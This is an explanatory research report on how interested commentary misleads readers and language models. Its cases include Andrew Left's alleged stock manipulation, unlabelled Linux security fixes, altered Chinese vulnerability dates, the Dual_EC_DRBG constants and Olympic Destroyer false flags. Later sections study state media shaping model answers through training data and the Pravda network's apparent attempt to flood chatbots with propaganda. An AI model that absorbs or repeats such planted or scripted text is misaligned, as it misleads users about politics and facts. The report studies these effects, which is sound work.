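The prosecution of Andrew Left supplied a named author with trading records and private messages, which Mitts lacked. Left published as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. The Justice Department's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that between 2018 and 2023 he repeatedly bet that a stock would rise or fall, published something that moved the price, and closed most of the position within hours or even minutes.

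| Company | Price at the time | Published target | What Left did next, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronos, August 2018 | $11.50 | $3.50 | Closed 61% of his bet by the end of the day |
| Nvidia, November 2018 | $144 | $165 | Sold everything within two hours, at $150–153 |
| Facebook, December 2018 | $129 | $160 | Sold 89% within six hours, at $126–134 |
| Beyond Meat, May 2019 | $86 | $65 | Closed 98% of his bet within 13 minutes |
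| American Airlines, June 2020 | $20 | $10 | Closed his whole bet within 43 minutes |

He sometimes placed his sell order before he published. Minutes before giving the electric-vehicle company XL Fleet a price target of $60, he allegedly placed an order to sell some of his shares at $27.50. The price was then about $25, so he was prepared to sell those shares after 7% of the rise he was about to predict.

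Left's messages show how he produced some of this analysis. On the morning of the Nvidia tweet, he asked a portfolio manager for "a thesis why nvda is oversold" and suggested taking the best ideas from recent analysts' notes. He had his conclusion before he had arguments for it, though the notes themselves may have been honest. A model trained on both the notes and Left's version could treat the same arguments as two independent opinions.

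He wrote partly for trading programs that scan the news. Prosecutors alleged that he used words such as "fraud" and "smoking gun" partly to attract them. On the day of the Facebook report, he wrote privately about publishing on big companies in the middle of the day: "what I'm really doing is switching algorithms".

He looked for amateurs. He told a hedge fund manager that "the best shorts are retail shorts", meaning shares owned mostly by private individuals, and later compared the Cronos trade to taking candy from a baby. Prosecutors alleged that he worked with some professionals, giving hedge funds advance notice of his reports and receiving part of their profits. This resembles Crawford's model, in which sophisticated players exploit the believers and don't fool one another.

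On 1 June 2026 a jury convicted Left of running a fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him on four counts, each concerning trades in one company. The Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* reports that he made at least $21 million in profit. It also reports that Nvidia's shares closed at $154 on the day of the tweet and fell to $144 the next day, almost exactly where they had started.

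Left testified that he believed everything he wrote, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. The government didn't need to prove otherwise. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) explains that the case did not depend on his reports being untrue, and that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had attacked. The defence argued that the law could not force a commentator to reveal his trading plans, and that readers had received the shares or the money they bargained for. The government replied that someone who recommends a share and announces his position tells a half-truth if he hides his intention to reverse that position. The trial court sided with the government.

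Left's disclaimer warned readers that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that he knew he would. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that the jury asked for more information about this disclaimer. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that the judge's instruction on half-truths borrowed a rule meant for companies that issue shares. The judge set sentencing for 31 August 2026. Left said he would appeal, so a higher court may still reject the half-truth theory.

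Short sellers have already changed their disclosures. Muddy Waters used to state that it would begin covering "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and it has since added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it would buy back many shares as soon as its report appeared. Human readers can learn from these notices what Left omitted, but the fact reaches a language model only if the software that extracts text from web pages keeps the fine print.

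### Interested investors who tell the truth

Short sellers also expose real frauds. In *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016), Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian studied small investors who had found overvalued companies but lacked the money to push prices down on their own. These investors bet against the companies, then published their evidence so that shareholders would sell. Prices fell, and the investors profited by correcting the overvaluation. They needed readers to believe them, which gave them a reason to publish evidence that others could check. Kovbasyuk and Pagano's theory, in which investors gain by advertising a real mispricing, predicts this behaviour.

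One of Left's trades shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of short seller apart. In January 2020 Muddy Waters publicised an anonymous report that accused the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee of inventing sales, and disclosed that it was betting against the company. Left replied on Twitter that app data and calls with competitors confirmed Luckin's accounts. According to the indictment, he had been betting against Luckin himself that morning, switched to betting that it would rise about an hour before the tweet, and sold 74% of his new position by the end of the day. In April Luckin disclosed that employees had fabricated about $310 million of sales.

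Left may have believed his tweet. He and Muddy Waters both stood to profit if readers believed them, and both disclosed their positions. A reader who distrusted every source with a financial interest would have dismissed the accurate report along with the mistaken reply. The report's detailed evidence was a better guide to who was right than either party's motive.

Investors also share good ideas with one another. Steven Crawford, Wesley Gray and Andrew Kern, in *Why Do Fund Managers Identify and Share Profitable Ideas?* (2017), analysed recommendations from the Value Investors Club, a website where selected investors post detailed write-ups for other members. (This Crawford is not the game theorist.) Both the buy and the sell recommendations were profitable. The paper offers two explanations for why members share them. Members get useful criticism in return, as firms do in the model of conversation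 between competitors, and they attract other buyers who help to correct the price.

This is good evidence that competitors can be honest with one another, but the club is an unusual setting. It selects its members and expects them to contribute, so each has a reputation to protect among people whose opinions are useful. An anonymous author on an open website has much less to lose. Outsiders see the club's write-ups only after a delay, so members have had time to act before a web crawler collects them.

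### True findings that stop being true

Honest text can mislead a later reader if the market has changed since. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They collected 97 signals that academic papers had found to predict share returns, such as a low price relative to a company's accounting value. They compared the returns from trading on each signal during the years the original paper had studied, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication.

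Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A signal that earned 1% a month in the original data would have earned 0.74% between then and publication, and 0.42% afterwards. The first drop shows how much the original researchers may have overestimated the signal by searching for patterns in a limited set of data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

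A model that learned the 1% figure from the original paper would now overestimate the signal by more than half its value, even though nobody deceived anyone and the paper reported its data correctly. More copies of the paper, or articles summarising it, would make the problem worse. To correct this, the model would need later evidence, or at least a general expectation that published signals weaken.

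The same numbers indicate what an expert loses by publishing. The return fell 43% between the second period and the third, from 0.74% to 0.42%. A trader who publicly described her own working signal might lose a similar share of its return. Academics are more willing to accept that loss because they build their careers by publishing.

### Invention, timing and silence

In the documented cases, authors misled readers mostly through their choice of what to publish and when. Hedge fund managers praised shares that really had done well and then sold them. Company managers published good news shortly before selling. Left presented a trade lasting a few hours as a firm view of what a company was worth. The clearest falsehoods in his case and Blodget's were about the authors themselves. On the evening of the Cronos report, for example, Left said on television that he had closed only a "small size"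 of his bet, when he had closed more than 60%.

Invented facts about companies appear less often in this evidence. That may be partly because neither Bushee, Taylor and Zhu nor Mitts based their findings on checking the texts sentence by sentence. Paid promotional articles, which researchers have identified partly by their language, may contain more invented facts.

Investigators can find withholding only where it accompanies something public, as when Left hid his plan to sell. Withholding could therefore be more common than selection or timing yet barely appear in the evidence.

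Researchers and prosecutors looked for misleading market commentary where the motive was strong or someone had already raised suspicions, so their results don't show how common it is overall. In large samples, Luo and the Wharton researchers both found average price movements of about 1%, much smaller than the jump in Nvidia's share price on the day of Left's tweet.

For a language model, the pattern of distortion matters more than its average size. To judge market commentary properly, a model would need information on what the author held, when she wrote and how she traded afterwards. The commentary sometimes states her holdings and the date, but her later trades usually appear only in private trading records.

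## What do security specialists distort or leave out in public?

Published advice about a security flaw informs attackers as well as defenders. While misleading authors in finance usually want readers to trade, security specialists more often want some readers to do nothing, so they make their text less informative. They often do this to protect people, but a language model trained on the text does not learn the missing facts either.

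### Repairs that don't mention the flaw

The kernel is the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. Its developers work in public and explain each change, called a commit, in an accompanying message. When they repair a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit), they normally explain the repair without mentioning the danger.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended leaving security labels off kernel repairs in a public email debate. Torvalds (2008) argued in *Linux 2.6.25.10* that announcing a security repair would help attackers, because most users get the kernel from a distributor, who may need another week or two to release the repair. He refused to add keywords that anyone could find with a simple text search. He also thought that security labels mislead, because developers often don't realise that a bug is dangerous, and users who installed only the labelled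 repairs would miss the others. He denied covering anything up and said he didn't deliberately obscure his messages.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH), who maintains the stable releases, takes the same position. When another developer asked for messages to state the security impact, Greg KH (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, replied that this was "pretty much impossible", because the team wants to tell the world about a flaw only after the repair is public. Nobody can edit the message afterwards, so the omission is permanent. The team also makes no announcements to anyone and has worked this way almost since 2005, according to Greg KH (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*. Under the policy in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, it keeps reports confidential "in perpetuity" unless the reporter agrees to publish.

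The policy has never been secret, but individual flaws become widely known only when someone outside the team draws attention to them. Copy Fail, which let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take control of it, became widely known in April 2026 after the people who had reported it published working attack code. Its entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, described the repair as undoing an earlier change and removing needless complexity. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Shepherd (2026) wrote, "This tells a user nothing." She accepted that a vague commit message might protect users for a while, but argued that a catalogue entry exists to inform them.

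A model that learned about Copy Fail only from that entry would treat the fix as routine cleanup. It might tell an administrator that the update could wait, and an AI agent choosing between code changes could make the same mistake. News coverage corrects this for famous flaws, but many fixes get no public notice.

Vague commit messages probably protect users for less time than they used to. Discussing flaws found with language models, Greg KH (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups now send the kernel team the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Attackers with similar tools can presumably find it too. Yet the practice of writing vague messages extends well beyond Linux. *Fixseeker* (2025) traces it to guidelines on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the developers privately before anyone tells the public.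 These guidelines recommend leaving any reference to security out of commit messages.

### How missing labels affect models

Models that look for vulnerabilities learn largely from past repairs. Researchers find commits that repaired a vulnerability and label the code those commits changed as vulnerable. The field still bases its training on datasets built this way, according to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026). If researchers don't recognise a silent repair, the dataset omits it or includes it as a harmless change.

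In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) combined 20 datasets, with more than 180,000 commits, and trained 270 models to recognise security fixes. Models given only the commit message did nearly as well as those also given the code. The models were therefore relying mainly on words that cautious developers leave out of commit messages.

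The team then removed the messages and tested the models on projects they had not trained on. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of harmless commits, every model missed at least 80% of the security repairs. Suppose a project has 10,000 commits, 100 of which repair vulnerabilities. A model would flag about 50 harmless commits and at most 20 of the repairs. Official warnings don't help quickly, because they appear a median of 25 days after the repair, if at all.

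These models had up to 80 billion parameters and were finetuned for this one task. The strongest general models may read code much better, and the duplicate reports reaching the kernel team suggest that some of them can find flaws without any label.

Wrong labels also make it hard to tell how good a model is. Loose and colleagues had experts check a sample by hand and found that the errors were concentrated in repairs with no CVE entry and distorted the test scores more than the training. *VulValidate* (2026) corrected the labels in two widely used datasets and compared five detectors' F1 scores before and after. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses vulnerabilities or raises false alarms. With corrected labels for both training and testing, F1 fell for all five detectors on one dataset and for four on the other. The original labels had probably inflated the scores, although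 the correction also changed which examples were in the test. On the second dataset, four of the five detectors did better on the same test after training on corrected labels. Each result comes from a single training run.

Higher rates of label error do harm training. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 30% label noise could lower F1 by more than 20%. None of these studies separates the effect of silent repairs from that of other causes of wrong labels, such as commits that mix a repair with unrelated changes.

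### Altered dates in China's vulnerability database

China's National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD) is a public catalogue like the CVE list. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), of the security company Recorded Future, found that it generally published flaws sooner than its American counterpart but was slow to publish some of the most dangerous ones. They concluded that the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency, was probably delaying publication while it checked whether it could use these flaws in its own attacks.

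Recorded Future later returned to the data and found that the database's operators had changed the original publication dates. The Register (2018) reports at least 267 altered entries. The new dates made the entries appear to have been published weeks earlier than they were, according to Dark Reading's *China's Vulnerability Database Altered to Hide Govt. Influence* (2018). In *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, Recorded Future interprets the changes as an attempt to hide the ministry's role from people who study such delays. The company, which sells threat intelligence, inferred that motive, but it could document the changed dates because it had seen the originals.

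A model trained only on the edited pages could describe each flaw correctly and still conclude that the database had published it promptly. More entries wouldn't correct this error, because the operators moved the dates in the same direction, but an older copy of the same page would. Web archives often hold several versions of a page, as Gawronsky found with news articles, but a developer who removes near-duplicates before training may also remove the evidence of the change.

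### A standard with unexplained constants

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved four methods for generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. The standard specified fixed constants for engineers to use but didn't adequately explain where they came from.

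In 2007 the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. They didn't accuse the NSA of doing so. Six years later, the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had deliberately built in the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that the agency should have dropped its support as soon as researchers pointed out the danger, but he didn't say that it had planted a weakness.

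The standard was written for engineers, and its instructions worked as described. If the reports are right, it misled them by omitting the one fact that would have stopped them using the generator. The training data for a model built in 2010 would have included product manuals and certificates that listed the generator as an approved method, and relatively few warnings from cryptographers. The approvals would have looked like many independent endorsements, although all of them rested on NIST's decision. A current model's training data probably includes enough later coverage to correct that impression.

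### Clues planted for analysts

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports that security companies began looking for whoever wrote it, and public suspicion soon fell on Russia, China and North Korea.

The best clue to who made Olympic Destroyer was a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which matched earlier software by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. But the security company Kaspersky found that the record didn't fit the rest of the program, and concluded on its research site, Securelist, that the attackers had copied it from a Lazarus program. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) gives further evidence, noting that the North Korean attackers had always protected their software with passwords of more than 30 characters,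 whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123". CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites an October 2020 statement in which the British government blamed Russia.

The attackers aimed the false clue at analysts. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told SecurityWeek that they had planted it "predicting that someone would find it", and had counted on forgery being hard to prove. An analyst who fell for it would have published a false conclusion in good faith. Checking the analyst's motives would not have exposed the error, because the attackers, who had a reason to deceive, wrote none of the commentary.

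Days after the attack on the Olympics, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that the mixture of clues might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers. Cisco's research group Talos also explained that attackers sometimes copy one another's features so that researchers blame the wrong group. A model trained that spring could have attributed the attack to North Korea with some confidence by counting matching clues, but not if it gave weight to these warnings. Today's training data also includes the correction, though the early articles are still online.

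### Threats that companies don't report

Honest reports can also mislead by what they choose to cover. Security companies publish accounts of the attacks they investigate, partly to attract customers. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ron Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared these accounts with those of independent research centres. They found that companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society, such as activists and charities, who can't afford expensive protection. Deibert has a stake in the subject too, because he directs the Citizen Lab, which investigates attacks on civil society.

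Security companies investigate only some attacks and publish only some of their investigations, and both steps can introduce bias. Suppose attackers target 1,000 businesses and 1,000 charities. If security companies investigate 40% of the attacks on businesses and publish a quarter of those investigations, they produce 100 reports. If they investigate 10% of the attacks on charities and publish a tenth of those investigations, they produce 10. The reports would then cover ten attacks on businesses for each attack on a charity, although the true numbers are equal. A model trained on them could wrongly reassure a small human rights group that spies are unlikely to target it, even if every report were accurate.

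### Admitting to a gap

Security specialists can also withhold information openly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

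Readers of this statement know that something is missing and roughly what it is, so they can ask the government about it or replace older cryptography as a precaution. When an omission is disguised, readers have no reason to do either. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes to a program repair vulnerabilities, but the messages describing all 100 read like routine maintenance. A reader who believes the messages will give each change almost no chance of being a security repair, while a reader who knows the developers' habits will give it a 5% chance. If the messages for the five repairs instead read "security repair, details withheld", both readers would know which changes to install first.

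Some developers publish security repairs without describing the flaw. *PatchSeeker* (2025) criticises a repair in the Jenkins project whose whole message was the word "SECURITY" and a number. That message doesn't explain the flaw, but it is a better label than a plausible description of a different change.

Torvalds objected to labelling security repairs because the code is public and a label would show attackers where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI could admit to their discoveries more safely because they named no algorithm. The kernel developers come closest to such an admission by being open about their policy of not labelling security repairs. Someone who knows the policy should treat any kernel update as possibly urgent, however dull its description. A model could draw the same conclusion only if it connected the policy with an individual update's description, and the two are usually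 in different documents.

Openness about a gap also has drawbacks. Three days before the joint statement, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to newer methods. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in security companies rose sharply.

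Outsiders also have to take much of the joint statement on trust. Both companies benefit from appearing capable and responsible, and nobody can check how serious a weakness is without the details. That week's news included plenty of speculation about which algorithms are broken, but it also reported that the companies are keeping the details secret. A model trained on it therefore has some basis for answering that the public doesn't know. A model trained only on text from before 2007 would have had much less basis for questioning the official approval of Dual_EC_DRBG.

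## How does commentary directed by states change what models say?

Governments sometimes mislead an enemy by talking openly about their plans. In July 2022 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told *The Times* that the president had ordered the army to retake the southern coast from Russia. Officials kept talking about an offensive around the southern city of Kherson, and Russia moved troops there from the east. Ukraine attacked near Kherson on 29 August, and on 6 September in the north-eastern Kharkiv region, where Russia's lines were thin. It retook thousands of square kilometres there within about a week. Taras Berezovets, a press officer for Ukraine's special forces, then told *The Guardian* that the publicity about the south had been a big disinformation operation.

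Outside analysts had repeated what the officials led them to expect. In early August the British Ministry of Defence, which published daily assessments of the war, predicted that the heaviest fighting would shift to a line from near Zaporizhzhia to Kherson. The ministry was Ukraine's ally, so it may have been helping the deception rather than falling for it. Journalists then quoted both the ministry and the Ukrainian officials. A model searching the web that August would probably have found broad agreement that the main attack would come in the south, although much of that agreement came from a few sources with a stake in the war.

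The officials' statements were partly true, since Ukraine did attack in the south and retook Kherson in November. American officials told reporters that Ukraine had planned a broader southern attack and narrowed it after war games that summer, so Reznikov may have been sincere in July. Berezovets also had a reason to make a success look planned. Whatever they first intended, Ukrainian officials misled Russia mainly by withholding the plan for Kharkiv, whereas the Allies in 1944 had invented an army.

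Today's models were trained on accounts of how the offensive ended, so the old predictions probably do little harm. No known study has tested how models handled those predictions at the time. Researchers have learned much more about state media, which repeat the same messages for years and often address questions that the outcome of a battle can't settle.

### State scripts in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed Chinese state media from training data to chatbots' answers in six studies. They used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

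They then looked for copied passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they compared every run of five words and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two documents that each contain 500 different runs and share 100 would score 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One found signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

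About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the subject. Pages about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

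Documents that shared passages with state articles outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that ratio compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. Searching for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way lowered the ratio to 12 to 1. Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with a state article.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. It chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave the first ten words of each to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. It then compared what the models wrote with the real endings. The models closely matched the endings of between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as well as phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

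The models had very probably seen the endings of the official phrases in training, rather than guessing them because official language is formulaic. When the researchers searched a sample of the corpus, they found that the official phrases had more varied endings than the other phrases, which made them harder to guess. We can't tell from memorised phrases how much the articles changed the models' answers on other questions.

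### What happens when a model trains on more of it

Waight and colleagues measured such a change by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding any that resembled the state articles. They then gave each copy the same finetuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

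The team asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. A copy retrained on only 6,400 scripted examples gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted articles had the largest effect. The table summarises how each version answered one question after 64,000 examples.

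| Added training text | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Ordinary Chinese web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads it |
| Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers | No, its political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted articles | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers became only slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%.

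This was the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the text given to a model and observed the result, so it is the best evidence that state text can cause a model to favour a government. The comparison with unscripted articles makes it less likely that Chinese-language news in general explains the whole effect. But the two sets of articles shared only broad topics, such as local politics, so the scripted ones may also have covered events that made the government look better.

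The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last, and language models tend to retain recent text better. Its training data also included little other Chinese text to offset them. When the team translated the finetuning examples into Chinese, the effect shrank, so a developer that finetunes heavily in Chinese might remove some of it. The main result still held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

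The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the articles' simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers changed somewhat too. If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should praise China's government more in Chinese than in English.

### Asking the same question in two languages

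Waight and colleagues tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time on average, which is close to chance, but on many of those questions they clearly favored the answers from one language.

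The team then used language models as judges to compare more answers. On questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese-language answer in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The difference didn't shrink in larger models. A check against human judgments gave similar results.

The same pattern appeared with real users' questions, which included 822 about Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 more from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political conversations with ChatGPT, about half the users wanted help writing something, such as a school essay, and about 30% wanted information or an opinion. Favourable wording could therefore end up in essays and reports as well as in answers. The study didn't measure whether this wording changed anyone's mind.

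The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the national language's speakers, so that one government could greatly influence text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers favoured its government. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

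This result is a correlation across 37 countries, and asking more questions doesn't enlarge that sample. Only ten of the countries, including Turkmenistan, Tajikistan, Vietnam and India, fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It also held when the team compared the answers with Spanish or Chinese ones instead of English ones, except for one model in the Chinese comparison.

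### Other reasons for languages to differ

Models may give more positive answers in languages they handle less well, and several countries with little press freedom have languages that are rare online. Waight and colleagues checked for this by asking models about the United States and China in each national language. The answers mostly didn't follow the same pattern, so a tendency to be positive in some languages can't explain the result. But this check can't rule out sincere patriotism. If the citizens of a country with a controlled press write more warmly about their own government than about others, a model could learn to do the same even if its training data included no state media.

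Censorship could also produce the result. Suppose 100 posts criticise a leader, 100 praise him, and the state deletes 80 of the critical ones. Praise then makes up 83% of what remains, even though the state wrote none of it. This would still be an effect of state control, but it would come from missing text rather than from the scripts.

Models' answers also differ between languages on subjects where governments don't necessarily direct the commentary. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political and social topics. The language of the question explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in answers as the choice of model. Models from different companies also leaned in similar ways in the same language. We would expect this if they had learned from much the same web pages, but it doesn't show who wrote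 those pages or why.

Some differences between languages may be chance. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) scored 62 political statements in each language it tested. For many languages, the margin of error included zero, so the models may have had no overall leaning. The largest deviation in its published scores was in Portuguese, and most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, which is in the middle category of press freedom.

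A developer's decisions can matter more than the language. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, answered 99% of their questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did. Chinese regulations apply directly to DeepSeek, so this gap may result from deliberate choices in finetuning rather than from the web pages the model was trained on.

The country a model was adapted for doesn't reliably predict its answers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared how four models built on Google's Gemma 3 responded to ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine. A version adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian claims least when asked in Russian, and one adapted for Russian users rejected them most firmly. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the questions, but with only four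 models, they can't separate these causes.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. Their argument is reasonable for China, where they found the text in a training corpus, found traces of it in commercial models and produced a similar effect in an experiment. For the 37 countries in the last study, which didn't include China, the evidence is mostly the correlation. They have since repeated the memorisation test and both comparisons between languages with newer models, and report that the results held.

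### Favourable answers and false beliefs

The judges in these studies chose the answer that reflected better on a government, and did not check which was true. A favourable answer in Chinese can be correct when the English one is too harsh. A model can also give a more favourable answer by selecting different facts, for example by describing China's economic growth and omitting its censorship.

When models were asked whether China's local elections are fair, the answer most favourable to the government was not the least accurate. The original Llama model answered that they were fair "to a certain extent". The version trained on scripted articles dropped that qualification and praised the government's strict oversight. The version trained on ordinary web pages made the more misleading factual claim, that China has a multi-party electoral system. China has eight small legal parties besides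 the Communist Party, but they accept its leadership.

A better test of belief would be to ask models for probabilities on questions with known answers. Kamińska and Klynina came closer by asking models to divide 100% between two opposing accounts of a disputed event or historical question. Even then, a model's stated probability may depend on how the question is worded. The 75% and 80% figures from the Chinese studies are therefore evidence that what models write changed, but they don't measure how many false things the models came to believe.

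### Text written for foreign readers

Chinese newspapers printed the scripted articles mainly for Chinese readers, and Xuexi Qiangguo teaches the party's ideas at home. Waight and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about how self-interested text gets into models and changes their answers, but not about text written to deceive rivals, as Ukraine's announcements may have been. When writing for a rival, a government might favour itself less openly, and it would have less power to remove competing accounts of events.

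State media also publish for foreigners, though persuading a foreign public differs from misleading an enemy's commanders. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in two public training corpora. The count includes articles from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as from government-controlled outlets. Among the English-language pages, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

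That rise happened mostly because independent outlets left the data. All state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change in 2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. State media can be far more prominent in languages with little text online, and they supply 17.8% of all Uyghur pages.

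A small country's version of events can also be hard to find in English. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had rejoined Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. A model that counted articles would find about 53 Russian ones for each Ukrainian one, but that ratio is not evidence of who is right.

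Li and colleagues tested how retrieving state media articles changes a model's answers. They asked four models from 2024 who owned disputed territories, using the languages of the countries that claimed them. Answers in different languages disagreed most when the search returned only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. That country's articles in its own language had a smaller effect. The English articles may have been more one-sided, or English text may have influenced the models more, but the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

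Searching all the claimants' state media together made the model's answers more consistent between languages, but not more accurate. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, and it tended to fall most when the model saw articles from every side. Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for territorial disputes, though, and newer models may weigh such articles better.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

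Since 2024, researchers have argued about a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots more than people. If so, it is an attempt to manipulate AI systems rather than expert commentary written for rivals.

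NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites' reliability, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest. NewsGuard took this as a sign that the flood of articles was working.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a later audit in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reached a different conclusion. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one several times in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% cited the network. Most of the answers that cited it also warned that the claim was doubtful, but about a third of these presented the network as one side of conflicting reports.

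The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. All 34 citations of the network came from narrow questions that closely followed stories on its own sites. None came from the three questions, out of 13, that were about widely debunked claims, although an even spread would have produced about eight. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network because they find nothing better, and that it hasn't corrupted them more generally.

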